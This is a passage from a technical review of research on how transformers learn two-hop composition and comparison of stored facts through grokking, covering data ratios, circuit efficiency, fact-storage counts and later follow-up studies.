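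They found a second possible reason for the delay. At a multiplicity of 40, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the bridge entity's last name from S[5, r1]. The probe's accuracy rose throughout grokking and was perfect afterward.

The structure of the task suggests why the last name would appear late. To complete "Barack's wife is", the network only has to produce the first name at this position, because it can predict the last name in the next step, once the first name is in the input. In a two-hop question the bridge never appears in the input. The upper layers have to look up the birth year of one particular person, and 40 people share her first name. Training on atomic facts therefore teaches the network to put only the first name at S[5, r1], and it has to learn from the compositions to put the last name there too.

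## 2024: the ratio of inferred to atomic facts sets the speed of generalization

How long the network memorizes before it can compose depends on the training data, which Wang and colleagues varied in two sets of runs. In the first, they kept the same 2,000 entities and changed φ, the ratio of inferred to atomic facts, by sampling more or fewer compositions. In the second, they held φ at 9 and changed the number of entities.

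### More compositions of the same facts

Networks at every ratio fitted their training data within 25,000 steps, a little later when there were more examples. Accuracy on unseen ID compositions rose much sooner at high ratios than at low ones. At φ = 7.2 it was still below 10% when the network had fitted its training data, but at φ = 18 it reached 96.7% before the network had done so. OOD accuracy stayed at zero at every ratio. Higher ratios also sped up generalization when the rule compared two entities' values instead of composing two hops, in runs with φ between 3.6 and 12.6.

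Zhang and colleagues interpret these results as showing a threshold, with grokking only when φ exceeds about 5.4. Wang and colleagues claim only that the ratio correlates with the speed of generalization. The difference matters for data such as 2WikiMultiHopQA, a collection of multi-step questions drawn from Wikipedia, for which Zhang and colleagues cite a ratio of about 0.5. If there is a threshold, no amount of training on such data would teach a network to compose, but if the ratio affects only speed, the training might just take extremely long. The runs lasted at most 96 hours, so a network that had not generalized by the end may just have been slow. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025), which defines the ratio separately for each relation, calls such thresholds approximate and says that they depend on the architecture.

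### More entities at the same ratio

Raising φ also enlarges the training set, from 245,200 examples at φ = 5.4 to 724,000 at φ = 18, so the first set of runs fits the critical-data-size hypothesis. The second set tests that hypothesis directly by adding entities while keeping the make-up of the dataset the same. Every entity still has 20 relations, so each additional entity brings 20 atomic facts and, at φ = 9, about 171 training compositions.

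The gap between the training curve and the curve for unseen ID compositions hardly changed as the dataset grew, and OOD accuracy stayed at zero. Wang and colleagues report the same result at other values of φ. If dataset size were decisive, the largest dataset should have had the shortest delay. They therefore propose that grokking depends on a critical data distribution rather than a critical data size.

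They plotted these curves against epochs. A dataset twice as large takes twice as many steps per epoch, so a network in a larger world takes longer to generalize when measured in steps. Venuto and Venuto saw this when comparing their small world with the standard one. Both worlds had 20 facts per entity and φ = 12.6, and both networks trained for the same number of steps. The network in the standard world generalized much later and did not reach full accuracy before training ended. They attribute the difference to the small world's density. But the standard world has ten times as many facts, so its network made only a tenth as many passes through the data, and that alone may explain the delay. Their comparison is also an indirect test of the original result, because it measures OOD accuracy under altered training data.

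The size experiment contradicts the older hypothesis less than the new name suggests, because Zhu and colleagues define the critical size for a given task, and a world with more entities is arguably a different task with a larger critical size. The experiment does rule out the idea that one fixed number of examples would be enough for worlds of any size.

### Counting stored facts

Wang and colleagues explain both results with the theory of circuit efficiency, according to which weight decay gradually favors the circuit that needs smaller weights. They count the facts each circuit has to store as a stand-in for the size of its weights, which they do not measure.

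The memorizing circuit has to store every training example, which in the standard dataset comes to:

facts stored by the memorizing circuit = 40,000 + 38,000φ

The generalizing circuit stores the atomic facts in its lower layers and a second copy of the second-hop facts in its upper layers, so it never stores more than 80,000 facts, whatever the value of φ. (The exact maximum is 78,000, because the 2,000 OOD facts never serve as second hops in training.)

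Wang and colleagues make this argument without numbers, so the figures below are calculated here from the dataset sizes. The second column shows what share of the roughly 722,000 possible ID compositions is in the training set.

| φ | Share of ID compositions in training | Facts in the memorizing circuit | Multiple of 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 28% | 245,200 | 3.1 |
| 7.2 | 38% | 313,600 | 3.9 |
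| 9.0 | 47% | 382,000 | 4.8 |
| 12.6 | 66% | 518,800 | 6.5 |
| 18.0 | 95% | 724,000 | 9.1 |

At φ = 7.2 the memorizing circuit has to store about four times as much as the generalizing one, and at φ = 18 about nine times as much. The generalizing circuit's advantage grows with φ, as the theory requires.

The count also explains why the number of entities makes no difference. With N entities, the memorizing circuit stores 20N + 19Nφ facts and the generalizing circuit at most 40N. Their ratio is (1 + 0.95φ)/2, which does not depend on N. The lack of an effect from the number of entities is better evidence for the argument than the first set of runs, because the data-size hypothesis also predicts the outcome of those runs.

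Wang and colleagues then varied the strength of weight decay at φ = 9. As they expected, the model generalized sooner with stronger weight decay and later with weaker weight decay. This only mildly supports the fact-count explanation, because weight decay should have the same effect under any theory in which the general solution needs smaller weights, including theories that don't involve stored facts.

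The argument has a gap at low ratios. A training set cannot contain more different second-hop facts than compositions, so the generalizing circuit's upper layers never need more entries than the memorizing circuit needs for its compositions. At φ = 1, for example, about 24,000 of the 38,000 ID facts would appear as second hops by chance. The generalizing circuit would then store about 64,000 facts and the memorizing circuit 78,000. By this count, the generalizing circuit stores fewer facts at every ratio, so the count cannot explain a threshold at 5.4 or at any other ratio. A real threshold would have to come from something the count leaves out, such as a difference in how much weight each kind of entry takes up.

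### What else changes with φ

In Wang and colleagues' dataset, the ratio φ also measures exposure, because an average ID fact serves as a second hop φ times. Training covers φ/19 of the possible ID compositions, so at φ = 18 only about 38,000 of the 722,000 are missing.

Neither set of runs separates the effects of these quantities. The first raises all of them together, and the second keeps all of them constant because every entity has 20 relations regardless of the number of entities. The evidence supports the general claim that the make-up of the data matters more than its size, but it doesn't show that the ratio in particular is responsible. To separate ratio from coverage, a researcher could give every entity 40 relations and keep φ at 7.2, which would lower coverage from 38% to 19%.

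The ratio and the average exposure are the same number, so the only way to separate them is to distribute exposure unevenly. Ye and colleagues did this by removing some facts from the second-hop role in training. Their network then failed on questions that needed those facts as second hops and answered the others as well as before. Facts that served as second hops more often became usable in that role earlier. A dataset-wide average can therefore hide large differences between individual facts.

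Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, propose another quantity that might matter. Suppose that "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother" both lead to Michelle, and the training set contains both phrases followed by "was born in", with the answer 1964 each time. This shared context is evidence that the two phrases are interchangeable, which allows a network to apply an answer it has seen after one phrase to the other. Chang and colleagues call two fragments like these functionally equivalent when they share at least k contexts and have the same answer in all of them.

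They tested this with three-symbol inputs. One random table turns the first two symbols into a hidden middle value, and another random table combines that value with the third symbol to give the answer. They used 50 different symbols and 10,000 training examples, and sorted the unseen questions by how many shared contexts linked them to training examples. The model learned to answer questions with more shared contexts much sooner, and still lagged on those with few after 50,000 epochs. On questions with no such link, accuracy stayed at chance, about 2%.

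The same measure can be calculated for the standard dataset, though Chang and colleagues do not do so. Each route to a bridge entity has about 19 possible ID continuations, and training contains each one with probability φ/19. Two routes to the same bridge entity therefore share on average 19 × (φ/19)², or φ²/19, continuations in training. This average is 1.5 at φ = 5.4, 2.7 at φ = 7.2, 4.3 at φ = 9 and 17 at φ = 18. The formula does not depend on the number of entities, so shared contexts explain the size experiment just as well as the count of stored facts does.

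The two explanations imply different results in a denser world. With 40 relations per entity and φ = 7.2, two routes would share only about 1.4 continuations, half as many as with 20 relations. The generalizing circuit would still store only about a quarter as many facts as the memorizing one. A sharp slowdown in generalization would therefore be evidence for shared contexts. Wang and colleagues used 20 relations per entity throughout, so their runs can't distinguish between the explanations.

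Chang and colleagues do have evidence that the required number of examples per fact depends on density. In their task, every symbol can combine with every other, so a world of n symbols has tables of n² entries, and each symbol takes part in more facts as n grows. They prove that a learner relying only on functional equivalence needs a training set that grows as

N ≈ nᶜ, with c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

leaving out logarithmic factors. The exponent they measured was 2.26, close to the value of 2.25 that the formula gives for k = 2. It stayed the same for GPT-2-style networks with 68 million to 1.5 billion weights. Doubling the number of symbols multiplies the table entries by 4 but the required examples by about 4.8, so each fact needs about 20% more examples. If this carries over to two-hop questions about entities, no single value of φ will be enough for every graph.

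Their experiments also suggest why a difference in speed can look like a threshold. When they tested each network 100 epochs after it had fitted its training data, accuracy went from failure to complete success at around 20,000 examples, about a third of all possible ID combinations. With a fixed stopping time, a network that generalizes too slowly looks the same as one that never generalizes.

### Varying the data in other worlds

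Zhang and Chen doubled the number of two-hop training sentences from 10,000 to 20,000, with 5,000 atomic facts in the part of the world that the sentences covered. ID accuracy rose, but OOD accuracy did not. The doubling raised φ only from 2 to 4, but it raised coverage from about 20% to about 40% because their entities have only about 10 facts each. In the standard world, 40% coverage would require φ = 7.6, which is another reason not to carry a value of φ from one dataset to another.

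A different team, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, trained networks on graphs with missing links that follow from rules, such as a grandfather link from two father links. Adding facts without adding entities, which makes the graph denser, improved accuracy on the missing links. It also raised the size of the smallest network that could reach the best accuracy. Larger networks did no better, and with very long training they could overfit and do worse. The task differs from two-hop questions because the input gives one relation instead of two and the network only has to pick the answer from ten options.

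In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and included compositions about only some of them in pretraining. Roughly 70% of each training mix was compositional text. With the best combination of formats, a GPT-2-style model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people who had appeared in pretraining compositions but not in fine-tuning. For people who had never appeared in a composition, accuracy was 1 to 2% with every format. They used a single mixing ratio, so the study doesn't show how accuracy changes with more or fewer compositions.

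It does show that adding compositions can reduce recall of single facts. In one condition, recall of single facts about the second group fell to 40%, compared with 97% when pretraining contained no compositions. Karmim and colleagues think this probably happened because compositions displaced biographies in the training batches. In the standard dataset at φ = 18, atomic facts make up less than 6% of the examples, yet the network still learned nearly all of them, perhaps because it trained on the whole set many times.

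### Chains of three and four facts

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how many training questions a network needs as the chain gets longer, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. Their larger world has 500 people in five layers of 100, and each person has 20 relations, such as "instructor" or "teacher", to people in the next layer. Questions start in the bottom layer and follow two, three or four relations, as in "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The training set contains all the single facts and a random sample of the questions.

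Yao and colleagues first trained the network on 20,000 two-hop questions, half of all that exist, and it answered 99.9% of unseen ones correctly. With the same number of three-hop or four-hop questions, accuracy was at most 2.5%. They then increased the number of these longer questions in steps until the network got more than 80% right. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

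| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share in training | Uses of each fact at its position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 10 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 100 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 1,000 |

Each added hop required ten times as many uses of every fact but half as large a share of the possible questions, so neither the number of uses nor the share of questions explains these requirements on its own.

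Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops. The trend is clear, but the exact rate is uncertain because they did not try fewer than 20,000 two-hop questions, and each of the other entries is the smallest amount that worked among the widely spaced sizes they tested. Four-hop accuracy was 6.3% with 1 million questions and 100% with 2 million, so the true requirement lies between the two. In a smaller world of 250 people and 10 relations, three hops needed 5 times as much data as two hops, and four hops needed 20 times as much.

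They also stopped training after 20,000 steps, or 40,000 for the largest task. Wang and colleagues' network at φ = 7.2 needed far more steps than that to generalize, so some of the smaller datasets might also have been enough with longer training. Yao and colleagues observed the same need for large datasets in pretrained GPT-2 and in networks of up to 770 million weights.

To find the cause, they allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops of the four-hop task and left 20 choices at each of the other two. The original 20,000 questions were then enough. They infer that the problem is the number of relation combinations, not the number of facts in the chain. But the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two, because with the first two relations fixed, each starting person always leads to the same person two steps later. The network could learn that connection as a single lookup,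 which would leave at most three hops. The number of possible questions also falls to 40,000, the same as in the two-hop task.

Chang and colleagues found a similar increase in required data by changing the number of symbols instead of the number of hops. The required data grew as a power of the number of symbols, with an exponent of 2.26 for two hops and 2.58 for three, so doubling the number of symbols multiplies the required data by about 4.8 for two hops and 6 for three. When the network learned to write out the intermediate values, the three-hop exponent dropped to 1.76, and the required data grew at nearly the same rate for tasks with two, three and five hops.

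Training on shorter questions first can reduce the number of longer ones needed, even without written steps. Yao and colleagues trained a network on two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions, and then four-hop ones. The network needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million, and 40,000 three-hop questions instead of 200,000, in addition to the shorter questions. Mixing all lengths from the beginning helped much less. Their explanation is that the early stages build the first lookups in the lower layers and the later stages add to them, while a network that starts with four-hop questions has to form the whole chain at once. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, used this approach for chains longer than two hops, introducing each new length only after the network had reached 95% accuracy on unseen questions of the previous one.

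## 2024: why comparison generalizes to new facts and composition does not

Raising φ made the standard network compose ID facts sooner, but accuracy on Test-OO stayed at zero at every ratio, with every number of entities and even after 2 million training steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this failure to where a transformer stores its facts. They support this explanation with a second task, comparison, in which the same kind of network does learn to use OOD facts.

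### The storage explanation

For the question e17 r5 r31, the network has learned that e17 r5 leads to e402 and that e402 r31 leads to e77. But the second fact is out-of-distribution (OOD), so no training composition used it.

The network retrieves e402 in layers 1 to 5, so it can look up the r31 of e402 only in layers 6 to 8. Layers don't share weights, so layers 6 to 8 can't use a fact stored only in layer 3 and need their own copy.

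Training creates a second copy of a fact in the upper layers only where the copy lowers the prediction error. It does so for ID facts, because at φ = 7.2 the average ID fact serves as the second hop in about seven training compositions, and a network without the copy would have to memorize each answer separately. The OOD fact about e402 appears in only one training example, where the model must predict e77 from e402 r31. The lower layers can look up e77 from those two tokens, and the upper layers only have to pass it on. A copy in the upper layers would not improve the answer, and weight decay would shrink it. When the model is given e17 r5 r31, e402 reaches the upper layers, but they have no stored fact that links e402 and r31 to e77.

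Wang and colleagues checked part of this account on questions made of two OOD facts. The state at r1 after layer 5 held the bridge entity and the state at r2 held the second relation, just as on ID questions. The failure therefore happens in the last three layers. The check does not show whether those layers lack the second fact or contain it in a form that the bridge entity cannot trigger.

On this account, OOD facts are missing only from the upper layers, so the network should still be able to use them as first hops but not as second hops. Wang and colleagues did not use the mixed test sets needed to check this, but Zhang and colleagues did and found this asymmetry. Their network began to improve on Test-OI late in training, after it had generalized to Test-II, while accuracy on Test-IO stayed near chance.

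Poor recall of the single facts cannot explain the failure. In most of the experimental conditions Karmim and colleagues tested, their model rarely answered the combined question correctly for people who had never appeared in a pretraining composition, even when it answered both single-fact questions correctly.

Wang and colleagues suggest that where a model stores facts might also explain why Yang and colleagues found weaker signs of the second hop than of the first in LLaMA-2. A large model may hold many facts only in its lower layers, because its training text rarely used them as a second step. This is a conjecture, since nobody controlled what was in LLaMA-2's training text. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the transformer's design, which does not share weights across layers. When they made the upper layers reuse the lower layers' weights, OOD accuracy rose, though much more slowly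 than ID accuracy.

### Comparing two entities

Like two-hop composition, the comparison task requires the network to combine two stored facts without writing out intermediate steps. The task has 1,000 entities, 20 attributes and 20 ordered values. Every entity has a random value for every attribute, which makes 20,000 atomic facts such as (Ann, age, 12) and (Bob, age, 9). Each attribute has its own three labels, which for age are "younger", "contemporary" and "older". A question names an attribute and two entities, as in "age, Ann, Bob", and the network has to give the right label, here "older". Each value is one arbitrary token, so the network has to learn from the training comparisons that 9 comes before 12.

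Wang and colleagues split the atomic facts into 18,000 ID and 2,000 OOD facts. The training set contains all of them, plus a random sample of comparisons between ID facts. At φ = 7.2, the network fitted this data long before it generalized, as it did with composition. It then learned to answer unseen comparisons, both between ID facts and between OOD facts.

This result weakens Allen-Zhu and Li's suggestion that generative language models may be inherently unable to make such comparisons. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their model on comparisons only after it had learned its facts, whereas Wang and colleagues trained on both together and for far longer. Wang and colleagues' task was also easier in one respect, because it used 20 ordered values instead of a ranking of 100 majors.

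As with composition, the network generalized sooner at higher ratios. The table lists the four ratios Wang and colleagues tried, with figures calculated from the dataset's sizes. The last two columns compare how much a memorizing circuit has to store with how much a circuit needs if it keeps one copy of each atomic fact.

| φ | Training comparisons | Share of possible ID comparisons | Memorizing ÷ generalizing, in facts | Memorizing ÷ generalizing, in bits |
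|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 64,800 | 0.4% | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 7.2 | 129,600 | 0.8% | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| 9.0 | 162,000 | 1.0% | 9.1 | 3.3 |
| 12.6 | 226,800 | 1.4% | 12.3 | 4.2 |

The column in bits is probably the fairer one, because a memorized comparison takes fewer bits to store than a memorized value. Picking one of 20 equally likely values takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, while a comparison has three possible outcomes and takes about 1.2 bits. By either measure, the advantage of the generalizing circuit grows with φ, as it does in composition.

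The third column shows a larger difference from composition, where the training sets covered between 28% and 95% of the possible ID cases. The storage account may explain this difference. In the composition task, the upper layers have to learn 38,000 second-hop facts one by one, each from compositions that use it. In the comparison task, they only have to learn the order of 20 values and the labels of 20 attributes, and a small sample of pairs is enough for that.

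### The parallel circuit

Wang and colleagues analyzed the comparison network with the same tools, the logit lens and activation patching. For the question "age, Ann, Bob", the finished network works as follows:

1. In layers 1 to 5, it retrieves Ann's age at the position of "Ann" and Bob's age at the position of "Bob".
2. At the position of "age", it prepares the three possible labels, which the logit lens can read there after layer 7.
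3. In layers 6 to 8, it compares 12 with 9 and fetches "older" from the prepared labels. The answer appears at the position of "Bob", the last token.

The two lookups in a comparison do not depend on each other. When Wang and colleagues replaced the first entity in the trained network's input, the state that held the second entity's value stayed the same. In composition, the second lookup cannot begin until the first has retrieved the bridge entity.

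A transformer applies the same layer weights at every position, so lookups at different positions but the same depth can use the same stored facts. Even if (Ann, age, 12) is OOD, it is still stored in the lower layers because the network had to learn it as a standalone fact, and the comparison only needs it there.

The values became readable only gradually during grokking, whereas in composition the bridge was readable from the start. Token order may be the reason. The atomic fact begins with the entity, so the network learns to produce 12 at the position of "age" after reading "Ann". In the comparison question, "age" comes first, and the value has to appear at "Ann". Training on atomic facts therefore directly teaches the first hop of a composition, but not the lookup that a comparison needs. The network was never trained on this reversed lookup for OOD facts, yet it learned to perform it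 for them too. It evidently overcame the change in word order, which fits the view that depth is what matters in composition.

Shared contexts, which Chang and colleagues proposed as the basis of generalization, don't explain the contrast as easily. They predict the failure in composition, because no training composition reaches e402 and then follows r31, so the network has no answer from training to reuse. But OOD facts never appear in training comparisons either, yet the network succeeds at comparing them.

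Comparison is still an imperfect control for composition, because the tasks differ in more than their circuits. A comparison question has three plausible answers rather than the 2,000 of composition, and every entity in the comparison data has every attribute. Either difference might make OOD facts easier to use, regardless of where the network stores them.

### A harder comparison with missing facts

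Wang and colleagues then removed the OOD facts from the training data. If Ann's age was one of these facts, no training example stated it. They added a random 3% of the comparisons between an entity whose value had been removed and one whose value for the same attribute was ID, then tested the network on comparisons between two entities whose values had both been removed.

Suppose the training data contain these four facts:

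- Ann is older than Carl.
- Carl's age is 12.
- Dave's age is 9.
- Dave is older than Bob.

Together these facts imply that Ann is older than Bob. To prove it, one has to find Carl and Dave, compare their ages, and chain the three comparisons. Wang and colleagues kept only questions for which every proof compares stated values and also chains comparisons or reverses one. The question doesn't mention Carl or Dave, and the search for them is large. Each of the two entities in the question occurs in more than 50 training facts on average, and each connecting entity in the proof is linked to more than 900.

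The full training set had 563,000 facts, about 28,200 per attribute. Wang and colleagues also gave these facts, as plain English sentences in random order, to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. One version of the prompt contained all the facts about one attribute, which was too much text for GPT-4 Turbo. The other contained only the roughly 5,400 facts in the neighborhood of the two entities, which are always enough to derive the answer. The models either answered directly or wrote out their reasoning. The three labels were equally common, so guessing scores 33.3%.

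| Model | Facts in the prompt | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5,400 (retrieved) | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28,200 (all) | 28.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5,400 (retrieved) | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Grokked transformer | none | 99.3% | not applicable |

Written reasoning made Gemini worse, largely because the model often concluded that the answer could not be determined. With all the facts in the prompt, it did so in 70.7% of cases, which Wang and colleagues counted as wrong. Most of the correct final answers also followed from reasoning that contained invented facts or logical errors. Gemini's 37.3% is probably not a real improvement on guessing, since all the published percentages are multiples of 1/150, which suggests about 150 test questions and a standard error of around 4 percentage points.

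During grokking, the network got better at producing Ann's age when given "Ann, age", although no training example stated her age. It could then answer questions with the ordinary parallel circuit, without having to search.

At the sampling rate used, each entity with a missing value appears in about 54 training comparisons with entities whose values are known. Two random values match one time in 20, so there is about a 94% chance that at least one of these comparisons is a tie. One training example is therefore usually enough to determine the missing value, and the other comparisons set upper and lower bounds on it.

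The table compares two different kinds of work. The network trained on the facts many times, so it could work out each missing value once and store it. The language models were given the facts once and had to find the relevant ones while answering. The network would need more training to absorb a new fact, whereas a language model needs only another sentence in its prompt. Wang and colleagues call memory in weights and memory in the prompt complementary, because weights can compress and connect facts but can also lose or distort them, while text in the prompt stays exact.

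The scores of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro are out of date, and there appears to be no published rerun of the task on newer models. The closest follow-up is *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) by Wang and Sun, two of the same researchers. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro between about 400 and 6,500 facts such as "Tom's number plus Amy's number equals Bob's number". The models had to infer an unknown number three steps away from any known one. A network with a modified design, which held the facts in its weights, scored higher than both, and its accuracy fell less as the problems grew. Standard transformers consistently failed. Gemini made no calculation errors, and 7 of the 10 mistakes they examined came from guessing without checking.

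*RECON* (2026) is a benchmark that tests AI agents' memory with questions about long case files. Among systems that had to work from the text, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, at 22.4%. Systems that received the underlying graph of dependencies still answered fewer than 55% of the questions correctly, so finding the facts was only part of the difficulty. Both studies suggest that combining many scattered facts remained hard for models released in 2025, but their tasks differ too much from the comparisons that Wang and colleagues designed to show how a newer model would do on those.

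### Measuring whether networks store facts twice

Wang and colleagues inferred the second copy of each fact from hidden states and from which questions the model gets wrong. They did not locate the copies in the weights. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025), David Johnston, Sergio Sanz and Nora Belrose looked for the copies by measuring how much small networks can learn.

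They start from an earlier finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that a fully trained transformer can store about 2 bits per weight. If that limit holds, the network size a dataset requires shows how many bits the network uses to store it.

Their data describe between 1,000 and 250,000 fictional people. Each person has 17 relations to other people, such as mother or boss, which the generator assigned at random, and four other properties, such as birth city. The networks learn one-hop questions and two-hop questions such as "What was Bob's mother's boss?" There are three ways to store the answers, which need different amounts of information:

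one copy of each fact: N · S

two copies of each fact: 2 · N · S

a separate entry for every two-hop answer: 17 · N · S

N is the number of people and S is the number of bits needed to state everything about one person. The names take up the same additional space in all three cases. In a world of 1,000 people, naming one person takes about 10 bits, so the 17 relations take about 170 bits per person. Two copies need 340 bits per person, and separate entries need about 2,900. The single copy works only if the network can apply the same lookup twice in a row, which a standard transformer cannot do if Wang and colleagues are right.

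Johnston and colleagues trained networks of 250,000 to 15 million weights until their error had nearly stopped falling, typically after 10 million steps. They calculated how many bits each network had learned under each of the three assumptions. Under the two-copy assumption, the number of bits per weight rose close to 2 before leveling off, which fitted far better than either alternative. When the networks wrote out the middle person before answering, the measurements came close to the estimate for a single copy. Once the name is written, the network can read it as ordinary input, so the lower layers can perform the second lookup as well.

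The result is more informative because the networks in this experiment were short of space. Storing each fact once would have left room for more facts, so a network that still needed space for two copies probably had no way to reuse one. Wang and colleagues' network has space to spare. At 2 bits each, the roughly 57 million weights in its layers could memorize its entire training set at φ = 7.2 about thirty times over. Weight decay, rather than a lack of space, favors the compact circuit there.

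However, the limit used for this comparison is uncertain. On one-hop questions alone, Johnston and colleagues measured only about 1.6 bits per weight, though earlier runs with different settings had come closer to 2. For the same networks, the two-copy assumption gives 2 bits per weight and a single copy would give roughly 1. A limit of 1.6 falls between these values, so the measurements would separate the two possibilities less clearly. The trend was similar but less consistent in networks with 12 layers instead of 4. The researchers say that the evidence is not conclusive.

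They also tested generalization by keeping certain elements out of the two-hop training questions, while every fact still appeared in a one-hop question. They separately held out first entities, first relations, middle entities, final attributes, and the pairs that make up each hop. Without written steps, their networks did not generalize to any of these cases, though they did generalize when only complete questions were missing from training.

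The storage account predicts the failure on facts that were missing as second hops. The failure on facts that were missing as first hops is harder to reconcile with it, because learning a fact on its own should put it in the lower layers, where the first hop needs it, and Zhang and colleagues did see gains on Test-OI. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. In the string e17 r5, the answer comes directly after r5, so the network has to retrieve it at r5, where the two-hop question also needs it. In "What was Bob's mother?", a question mark comes before the answer. The network can look up the mother at the question mark, in which case it never learns to retrieve her at the word "mother". If this is correct, the first hop transfers only when the training format requires retrieval at the same position as the two-hop question. Johnston and colleagues did not test this.

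Another result conflicts with the work of Wang and colleagues, who could read the bridge with the logit lens, which requires no training. Johnston and colleagues trained linear probes to read the middle person from the hidden states, and found it no easier to read in networks that seemed to compose facts than in a network that memorized answers. In the largest network, the probe's error at the relation word after the last layer was 3.81 for the middle person and 3.82 for an arbitrary relation of the first person, compared with 6.47 for uninformed guessing. This doesn't refute the two-copy claim, since a network may encode the middle person in a way that a linear probe misses, but it leaves the capacity measurements and the generalization tests as the evidence for the claim here.

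### What would falsify the explanation

A standard transformer that learned to answer Test-IO questions from the standard training data would contradict the storage account, but no published run has produced one. Changing the data is a weaker test, because the account only requires that the upper layers somehow acquire the facts. Venuto and Venuto got an ordinary transformer to compose OOD facts by also presenting single facts at the position of the second hop, so the transformer's design does not make the failure inevitable. The network still failed when they presented only the OOD facts this way, and not the ID facts. Presenting facts at the right position is therefore not enough, and any copy of the OOD facts in the upper layers must have been unusable.

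That result bears on the weakest step of the argument, which infers from a failed second hop that a fact is missing. Zhang and colleagues argue that the upper layers do train on OOD facts but learn only to pass on finished answers. Both views predict failure on Test-IO and Test-OO, so accuracy on those sets cannot distinguish them.

Weight sharing tests this account because a single shared store of facts should make a second copy unnecessary. If storage is the main obstacle, networks with shared weights should sometimes compose OOD facts, and they do. But Zhang and Chen list further conditions that their looped networks had to meet, so a shared store may not be sufficient.

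A more direct test would be to erase a fact from particular layers. According to the storage account, a grokked network that lost what layers 6 to 8 contain about "Michelle was born in 1964" should still complete that sentence but fail on "Barack's wife was born in". Removing the fact from layers 1 to 5 should have the reverse effect, at least if the upper layers can't complete the first sentence by themselves. If one erasure always destroyed both abilities, the network would hold only one copy. The test requires finding the relevant weights, which neither Wang and colleagues nor Johnston and colleagues identified.

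The comparison task could also supply the control it lacks. A network could learn to answer whether Barack's wife is older than Bob, which requires finding Michelle before looking up her age, while Bob's age can be looked up directly. The labels and values would be the same as in the ordinary task. Under the storage account, the network should be able to use an OOD fact about Bob's age but not one about Michelle's. If it handled both equally well, the order of the lookups could not explain the difference between comparison and composition.

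## 2025: three phases of training and the clustering of bridge entities

The storage explanation predicts that a network can use OOD facts as first hops. Ye and colleagues tested this in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (May 2025, presented at NeurIPS later that year). They trained a network on the standard dataset and asked it the mixed questions that Wang and colleagues had left out.

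### Three phases of training

Ye and colleagues divide the training run into three phases:

- **Phase I, memorization.** The network fits the atomic facts and the training compositions but answers very few unseen questions.
- **Phase II, ID generalization.** Accuracy on Test-II rises. This is the delayed generalization that Wang and colleagues had seen.
- **Phase III, cross-distribution reasoning.** Accuracy on Test-OI rises too. This takes longer than phase II, and Ye and colleagues trained for up to three weeks to observe it reliably.

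Accuracy on Test-IO and Test-OO never rose. For the bridge entity e402, the r9 fact is ID and the r31 fact is OOD. After phase III the network can answer e17 r5 r9 and e63 r8 r9 but not e17 r5 r31 or e63 r8 r31, so whether it succeeds depends only on the second hop.

Wang and colleagues had concluded that transformers fail to generalize composition to OOD examples. Their score of zero was right for the questions they asked, in which both facts were OOD, but those questions were a small and unusual sample. Of the about 78,000 two-hop chains in the standard world that contain an OOD fact, only about 2,000 contain two. Another 38,000 have an OOD fact as the first hop and an ID fact as the second, and the network does learn to answer questions like these. Zhang and colleagues saw the same asymmetry but describe the improvement on Test-OI as only partial.

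### Which training examples the network needs

Ye and colleagues then removed parts of the training data to see which abilities disappeared. In one run they trained the network only on compositions, with no atomic facts. No training example stated that e17 r5 leads to e402, yet the network learned to answer Test-II questions. When they put the ID facts back, it learned to answer them much earlier. They left the OOD facts out of both runs to keep the comparison fair.

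So a network can learn to compose facts without ever seeing the bridge entity named. It presumably learns from shared contexts, which were the only thing the networks that Chang and colleagues trained could learn from.

The second hop needs more specific training. Ye and colleagues showed this by removing some ID facts from the second-hop role. If (e402, r9, e1204) were one of these facts, the network could still train on questions that begin with e402 r9, but not on questions that reach e402 through a first hop and then follow r9. The trained network could use such facts as first hops but not as second hops.

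Ye and colleagues ran this experiment with and without atomic facts in the training data and got the same result. In the run with atomic facts, the network had trained on (e402, r9, e1204) alone and as the first hop of compositions, but it still couldn't use the fact as a second hop. ID facts like this one behaved the same way as the OOD facts in Test-IO, which suggests the network fails on Test-IO because it has never used those facts as second hops.

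The evidence that frequent use as a second hop speeds up learning comes from a copy of the network saved early in phase II. Its accuracy on Test-II questions was higher when their second-hop fact had served in that role more often in training. (The paper says that Test-OI accuracy was about 50% at this point. It probably means Test-II, because Test-OI accuracy rises only in phase III.)

This comparison is weaker evidence than the removal experiment. A fact about e402 serves as a second hop more often when more facts lead to e402, so facts with high counts also have well-connected bridge entities. The network might do better on them because it has trained more on the entity rather than on the particular fact.

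Karmim and colleagues found that the form of the training examples also matters in English text. When the compositions in pretraining named the bridge person, their model correctly answered only 2% of new two-hop questions about the people in those compositions. When the compositions left the bridge person out, as the test questions did, it answered 54% correctly, or 71% if the compositions were written as triples instead of sentences. But they couldn't confirm the difference between the two hops, because the people they excluded from compositions had friends and enemies only among themselves, which made every question about them a Test-OO question.

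### Moving a bridge entity from one question to another

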